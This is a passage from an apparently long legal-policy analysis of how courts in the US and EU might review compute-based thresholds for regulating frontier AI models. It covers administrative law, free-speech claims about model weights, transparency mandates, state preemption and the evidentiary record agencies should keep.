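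The Court repeated the principle in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938) while upholding a federal ban on shipping "filled milk" (skimmed milk with added vegetable fat) between states. The same company, since renamed Milnot, challenged the ban again, and in 1972 a federal judge in Illinois ruled in its favour because shops could by then legally sell imitation milk products very similar to the one Congress had banned.

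Such victories are rare. In *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981), the Court let challengers bring evidence against a law's factual basis but held that they lose if the question is at least debatable. The developer would have to show that training compute had become useless as an indicator of danger, not just less reliable. Compute still distinguishes strong models from weak ones of the same year fairly well, and if that remains true in 2030, the compute threshold will survive.

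The developer might also call the law a bill of attainder, meaning a law that punishes without trial, if the threshold seemed designed to catch particular firms. That argument is weak against a numerical threshold. In 2017 Congress went further and banned the Russian company Kaspersky Lab's software from federal computers by name. A federal appeals court upheld the ban in 2018 because it found that Congress was protecting the computers, not punishing the company.

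### A number chosen by an agency

Judges look much harder at a number that an agency has chosen. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the government's decision to scrap a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Officials had concluded that the rule would do little good, since manufacturers planned to fit almost all cars with automatic belts, most of which drivers could easily detach. But officials had never considered requiring airbags alone. Under the ruling, an agency must examine the relevant data, explain how the facts it found support its choice, and consider every important aspect of the problem.

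Lower courts have used this test to reject numbers based on old facts. The Federal Communications Commission once barred any cable company from serving more than 30% of the country's pay-television subscribers. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the cap because the commission had not properly accounted for satellite television, which had grown into a serious competitor. In *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2012), another appeals court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's approval of a Californian smog plan. The agency had approved the plan in 2010 using 2004 figures, although newer emissions data were available.

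If an agency had set the 10^26 line, the developer in the 2030 case would have a good chance of winning. The agency could not simply say that the figure came from the 2023 executive order, which gave no reason for it. The developer could also quote *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article that recommends compute thresholds as a filter but also recommends a mechanism for updating them. Judges usually accept a number within a reasonable range if the agency explains how it got there, but the appeals court in Washington held in 1982 that an agency may not pluck a number out of thin air.

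This difference gives lawmakers an awkward incentive to put the number in the statute and never change it, because an agency that updated it every year would have to defend each decision in court. The model clause above accepts some of that risk. A court would review the clause's starting lines and automatic halving leniently because they are part of the statute, so only the agency's decisions would need the fuller defence.

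An agency also has to show that it had the power to choose its trigger. Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* the Supreme Court told judges to decide the meaning for themselves. If a law covered "frontier models" without defining them, a judge would decide whether a model that had fallen well behind the best still counted. The FRONTIER Act would avoid most of this uncertainty by expressly letting an Under Secretary change the trigger by regulation. A court would then check only whether the official had stayed within that power and given adequate reasons.

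Congress cannot delegate this power without guidance. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a telephone and internet subsidy fund whose size depends on an agency's decisions. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for six justices that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the limits of its authority. The FRONTIER Act probably meets this test, since its catastrophic-risk standard governs every change to the thresholds. The model clause should meet it too, because it names the two groups of models it is meant to cover, although the three justices who dissented in 2025 might want more guidance from Congress.

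An agency with no new statute would be in a much weaker position. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that government approval of AI models would need new legislation, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to restrict AI development, so this is a concession from people who favour approval.

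Lawmakers who want the final say on each new threshold must pass a law. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a single chamber of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision. A clause that let the Senate alone veto a new threshold would therefore be invalid. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill avoids this problem by using a joint resolution, which must pass both chambers and go to the president.

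### Asking an agency to reopen an old number

When a company challenges a rule, the court normally judges the rule on the evidence the agency had when it adopted it. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), the Supreme Court let companies sue within six years of a rule first injuring them, however old the rule is. A firm founded in 2034 could therefore challenge a trigger that an agency set in 2027, but the case would still be mainly about what the agency knew in 2027.

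The firm can raise newer evidence by petitioning the agency to change the rule and suing if the agency refuses. Judges seldom overturn a refusal, but they have done so when the facts behind a rule no longer held. In the 1970s the Agriculture Department restricted the chains and other devices that trainers could put on show horses' legs, and allowed some that it thought harmless. A study the department had commissioned later indicated that some of the permitted devices injured horses, but the department refused to revise the rule. In *American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng* (1987), the appeals court in Washington found the department's explanation inadequate and sent the question back to it.

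In that case the rule was too lenient. A safety group could use the same procedure to ask for a lower AI threshold, citing tests of dangerous models below the current one. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), which began when private organisations petitioned for limits on greenhouse gases from new vehicles, the Supreme Court held that an agency's reasons for refusing must come from the statute. An AI agency that refused because a change would be unpopular with industry would lose, unless its statute made that relevant.

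A deadline makes an agency's inaction easier to challenge. Under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), a court can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires. A court can therefore enforce a duty to review the threshold every two years, as in the FRONTIER Act, but probably not a general duty to keep the threshold appropriate.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

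If releasing a model is speech, judges will demand better evidence for a trigger, whether a legislature or an agency set it. The argument that it is speech starts with a software case from the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program and export rules required a licence. A federal judge held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 and struck down the licensing scheme, partly because it gave officials unlimited discretion. But the court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

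The panel had explicitly left open the status of object code, the version that a machine runs. A model's weights are closer to object code, because people can't read them the way they read source code. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If they are right, a developer could freely publish a paper describing its training method but still need permission to release the trained model.

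Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, takes the opposite view for TechFreedom, a think tank that usually opposes technology regulation. He relies on the public's right to receive information from any source, and on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices of what to show users as expression. He argues that a developer likewise expresses itself when it selects training data and decides what its model will refuse to discuss. Elon Musk's xAI made a similar claim when it sued Colorado in April 2026, calling developing a model an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

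Courts have not settled even the easier question of whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case against Character.AI over a teenager's death, was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Bartholdi's argument is also stronger for rules that restrict expression directly, such as a rule on which political opinions a model may express. It is weaker for a rule on whether a model can break into a computer, because that rule concerns what the model does, whatever its developer wanted to express.

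That distinction decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), about a magazine that posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. A federal appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld the order to take it down, because the order was aimed at what the program did. The court applied a middle-level test, which requires a substantial government interest and a rule that does not burden much more speech than necessary. A trigger based on hacking skill would probably face no stricter test. One based on a model's persuasive power would be easier to attack as a restriction on content.

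### Approval before release

A rule that requires official permission before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be invalid. Mark and Scher think that approval of AI models could survive as an "administrative" restraint, one with built-in procedures that protect the applicant. The model for those procedures is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, and the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the scheme lacked three safeguards:

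- The censor must go to court to stop the film, and must prove its case there.
- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and last for a fixed time.
- The court must decide promptly.

In 1971 the Supreme Court set deadlines for these safeguards when customs officers seized imported material as obscene. The government had 14 days to start a court case, and the court had 60 days to decide it. If an AI law allowed 30 days for testing and then used the same deadlines, the longest wait would be 104 days. A judge might still object to the 30 days, because they would pass before any court case began.

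The leaked Anthropic draft would satisfy the first safeguard, because the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court. If the First Amendment applied, the licence requirement that Commerce imposed on two Anthropic models in June 2026 would meet none of the three, since officials published no standard, set no time limit and did not go to court. A trigger that ignores content may need fewer safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit rule for park events with more than 50 people without requiring the *Freedman* safeguards, but it still required clear standards and access to the courts.

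Calling a scheme voluntary does not always protect it in court. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of books it found objectionable, and a police visit often followed. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship. Executive Order 14409 lets developers decline to submit their models, but the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) that the order does not address what happens to developers that decline. A developer that refused and then received a licence requirement like Anthropic's could argue that the government had punished it for refusing, but it would need evidence that the two were connected.

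### Why stricter review needs current evidence

*Beach* allows a government to win on guesses, but under the middle-level test it must show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it. The cable industry used this test to challenge a law requiring cable systems to carry local television stations. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court found the evidence too thin and sent the case back. After 18 more months of fact-finding, the Court upheld the law in 1997 by five votes to four. The government was able to produce the missing evidence because stations really were losing their places on cable. It might not be able to do so for a compute threshold that no longer matched the danger.

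Under strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, the government must also show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. An old compute threshold would probably fail because it covers harmless models, like the 2030 developer's, and a capability test would restrict less speech. Exempting the distilled model would also weaken the government's case. When the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it doubted that the state was really pursuing its stated aim, because the state had left other violent media alone.

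Governments do better in court when they can cite national security. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the Chinese-controlled app to change owners or close in the United States. The justices applied intermediate scrutiny and gave substantial weight to Congress's predictions about what China might do with users' data. A court might likewise defer to a prediction that a new class of models will help attackers. But the prediction behind the 2027 threshold would be three years old when the developer sued. By then the agency would have reviewed many models and could no longer argue that their capabilities were unknown.

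### Duties to publish

Transparency laws burden companies less than approval requirements do, but courts may review them more closely, because requiring a company to publish something compels it to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts choose among. Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The middle test, from *Central Hudson* (1980), covers commercial speech and requires that a rule be no more extensive than necessary. The easiest test to satisfy, from *Zauderer* (1985), applies to "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures and requires little more than that they be reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not unduly burdensome.

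The test case concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and asked the court to suspend the law. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI presented its arguments there on 18 November and that the court had published no decision by 28 November.

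AB 2013 has no compute threshold, but the ruling could affect the laws that do. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win but warns that repeated requests for injunctions could switch such laws on and off unpredictably. Columbia University's Knight Institute, which usually defends free speech against governments, also filed a brief for California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that transparency laws can break AI companies' monopoly on information about their systems.

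If the Ninth Circuit adopts the *Central Hudson* test, the compute threshold becomes easier to attack. A state would have to explain why a duty to publish safety reports needs to cover every large developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP, which would be harder in 2030, with 200 models above the threshold, than in 2025, with two. An old threshold would be much easier to defend under the *Zauderer* test, but that test may not apply to SB 53, because an assessment of catastrophic risk is a judgement rather than a fact like a compute total. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk.

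Drafters can reduce the legal risk by following Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice to ask companies for facts without making them adopt the government's view of a disputed question. For a trigger, that means requiring companies to publish the compute total, the tests they ran and the scores, and leaving the agency to decide whether the model is dangerous. The reports would be less informative, because a developer's own judgement of its model is one of the things the public most wants to know.

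### State laws and the lawsuits of 2026

Federal law could also override state triggers. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 seeks to discourage and challenge state AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by order alone, as the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), which involved a presidential memorandum that conflicted with Texas's rules on criminal appeals. The order therefore relies on lawsuits, funding conditions and proposals to Congress. It created a Justice Department task force to bring the lawsuits and told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that Colorado's was the only state law the order named.

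Colorado's law required developers to prevent their systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department (2026) announced on 24 April that it was joining the case. This was apparently the government's first attempt under the order to have a court strike down a state AI law (Proskauer, *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, 2026). No judge ruled on the constitutional claims. The court paused enforcement at the request of both sides, HR Dive reports, and by July Colorado had repealed the law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) nonetheless calls the law the centre of the federal campaign.

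The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated equal protection by making companies take account of race and sex. That argument does not apply to a compute threshold, but the department's filing against Minnesota is more relevant. Minnesota forbids software operators to let users make fake nude images of real people, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued over the law in July, and *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department told the court in August that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The department could make the same argument against SB 53.

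A district judge refused to suspend the Minnesota law, partly because xAI had waited too long. On 2 October a federal appeals court suspended it while the case continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The law had been in force for two months.

Congress can override state triggers. Hung's *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026) recounts that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026 would stop states "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The wording matters because the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress cannot order state legislatures not to pass laws. Congress must instead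 regulate companies directly or give them a right to be free of state rules. The draft pairs its ban with federal duties for developers, which makes the ban easier to defend.

Even without an act of Congress, a company can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, as xAI did against Colorado. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs. Under that decision, a state may regulate what companies sell there even if they have to change how they work elsewhere. The three state AI laws treat local and outside developers alike, so the claim is weak.

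Outdated evidence for the trigger could strengthen a Commerce Clause challenge. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the Supreme Court struck down an Iowa law that allowed 55-foot trucks but barred 65-foot double trailers. Iowa said the longer trucks were more dangerous, but the trial evidence showed they were about as safe. If a developer proved that models trained with just over 10^26 operations were no more dangerous than those just under it, the state would have to explain what purpose its threshold served. The developer would also have to show a heavy burden on commerce, which is hard when the main duties are to publish and report.

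No court appears to have ruled on a compute threshold. Advocacy groups sue as well as companies, and in November 2026 some asked a court to freeze new models from the largest developers because of catastrophic risks (Scripps News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*, 2026). A judge in such a case has no statutory threshold for requiring approval. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts might treat training compute as an indication of whether a developer could have foreseen harm. Courts would then be using an ageing measure that no legislature had adopted and no agency could update.

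### The European Union

EU courts require a measure to be proportionate, meaning suitable for its aim and no more burdensome than necessary. When lawmakers have made a complex technical judgement, the Court of Justice overturns the measure only if it is manifestly inappropriate. In *Afton Chemical* (2010), a manufacturer challenged limits on a metallic fuel additive, set at 6 milligrams of manganese per litre from 2011 and 2 from 2014. The scientific evidence of harm was uncertain, but the Court upheld the limits because lawmakers may act on a plausible risk before the science is settled.

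The 10^25 threshold would very probably survive the same review, because judges would look mainly at what lawmakers knew when they adopted the AI Act in 2024, and because a developer can try to rebut the presumption. A challenger would have stronger arguments against the weak points of Article 52, such as the missing deadline for a decision, than against the threshold itself. A company fined by the Commission could also ask the court, under Article 277 of the EU's founding treaty, to disregard the threshold in its case.

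EU law goes further than American law in requiring institutions to update outdated rules. In *Agrarproduktion Staebelow* (Case C-504/04, 2006), a German farm objected to a rule that required the slaughter of cattle raised alongside an animal with BSE, or mad cow disease. The farm argued that newer science had made the rule unnecessary. The Court upheld the rule, but added that when new information changes the perception of a risk, or shows that milder measures would contain it, the EU institutions must see that the rule is amended. It placed this duty on the Commission in particular, because the Commission proposes legislation.

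The Commission can change the AI Act's threshold by delegated act, without proposing legislation, but it would be hard to force it to do so. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the General Court held that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, but that legislation set a deadline of 13 December 2013. The AI Act uses the words "when necessary" instead, so a government that sued would first have to prove that a change was necessary. Suing would be even harder for companies, because the treaty restricts who can sue over a failure to act.

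Under Article 290 of the treaty, a delegated act may change only non-essential parts of a law, and political choices belong to Parliament and the Council. Article 51(3) plainly allows the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26. If the Commission raised it so far that only two companies were covered, a government could argue that the Commission had changed the purpose of the Act. The same objection would apply if the Commission replaced compute altogether with a test of company size, because Article 51(3) lets it amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators but does not mention a company test.

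### The record to keep

A government that starts collecting evidence only after it is sued will be too late. Judge Bernal ruled nine weeks after xAI filed its complaint. An American agency also cannot defend a decision with new reasons in court, because under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) courts judge the decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. The agency therefore needs most of the following on file before the trigger takes effect.

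| What to hold | What it should contain | Challenge it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dated evidence | Every figure behind the line, its date and source, and a saved copy | The facts have changed |
| Reasons for the number | Why this value and this measure; which others the agency considered and why it rejected them | The agency ignored an alternative, as in *State Farm* |
| Log of reviews | Each yearly decision, including "no change", with the audit results and replies to objections | The agency refused to reconsider |
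| Record of exits | Applications, time taken, results and published reasons | The rule burdens harmless models without need |
| Procedure for delay | The longest possible wait, who goes to court and who has to prove what | The rule is an unlawful prior restraint |

The agency's reasons should include at least one lower and one higher threshold that it rejected. For a testing line of 10^25, the file might show that 3 × 10^24 would have added 90 models, two of them dangerous, and that 3 × 10^25 would have missed six dangerous ones. Even if those figures are rough, a judge can see that the agency compared the consequences of setting the line too low and too high.

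An exemption process helps defend the trigger most if it works quickly. A developer that could have obtained an exemption in 60 days will struggle to convince a judge that the trigger is causing it serious harm, and the court may tell it to apply first. If the log shows that applications take a year, or that none has ever succeeded, the challenger can use that record as evidence against the trigger.

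A court can read classified evidence privately, but judges may give it less weight because the developer cannot respond to it. In the *TikTok* case, the Supreme Court upheld the law on the public record alone. The NSA's test tasks can stay classified without much harm to a future defence of the trigger if a public document gives the reasons for the threshold.

A good record can also help a challenger, who will obtain and quote any audit showing that models below the line are as dangerous as those above it. In *Comcast*, the court was especially critical because it had told the commission eight years earlier to consider satellite competition. An agency that finds a fault in its line should change it or record why it is keeping it, with the date and the name of the official who decided.
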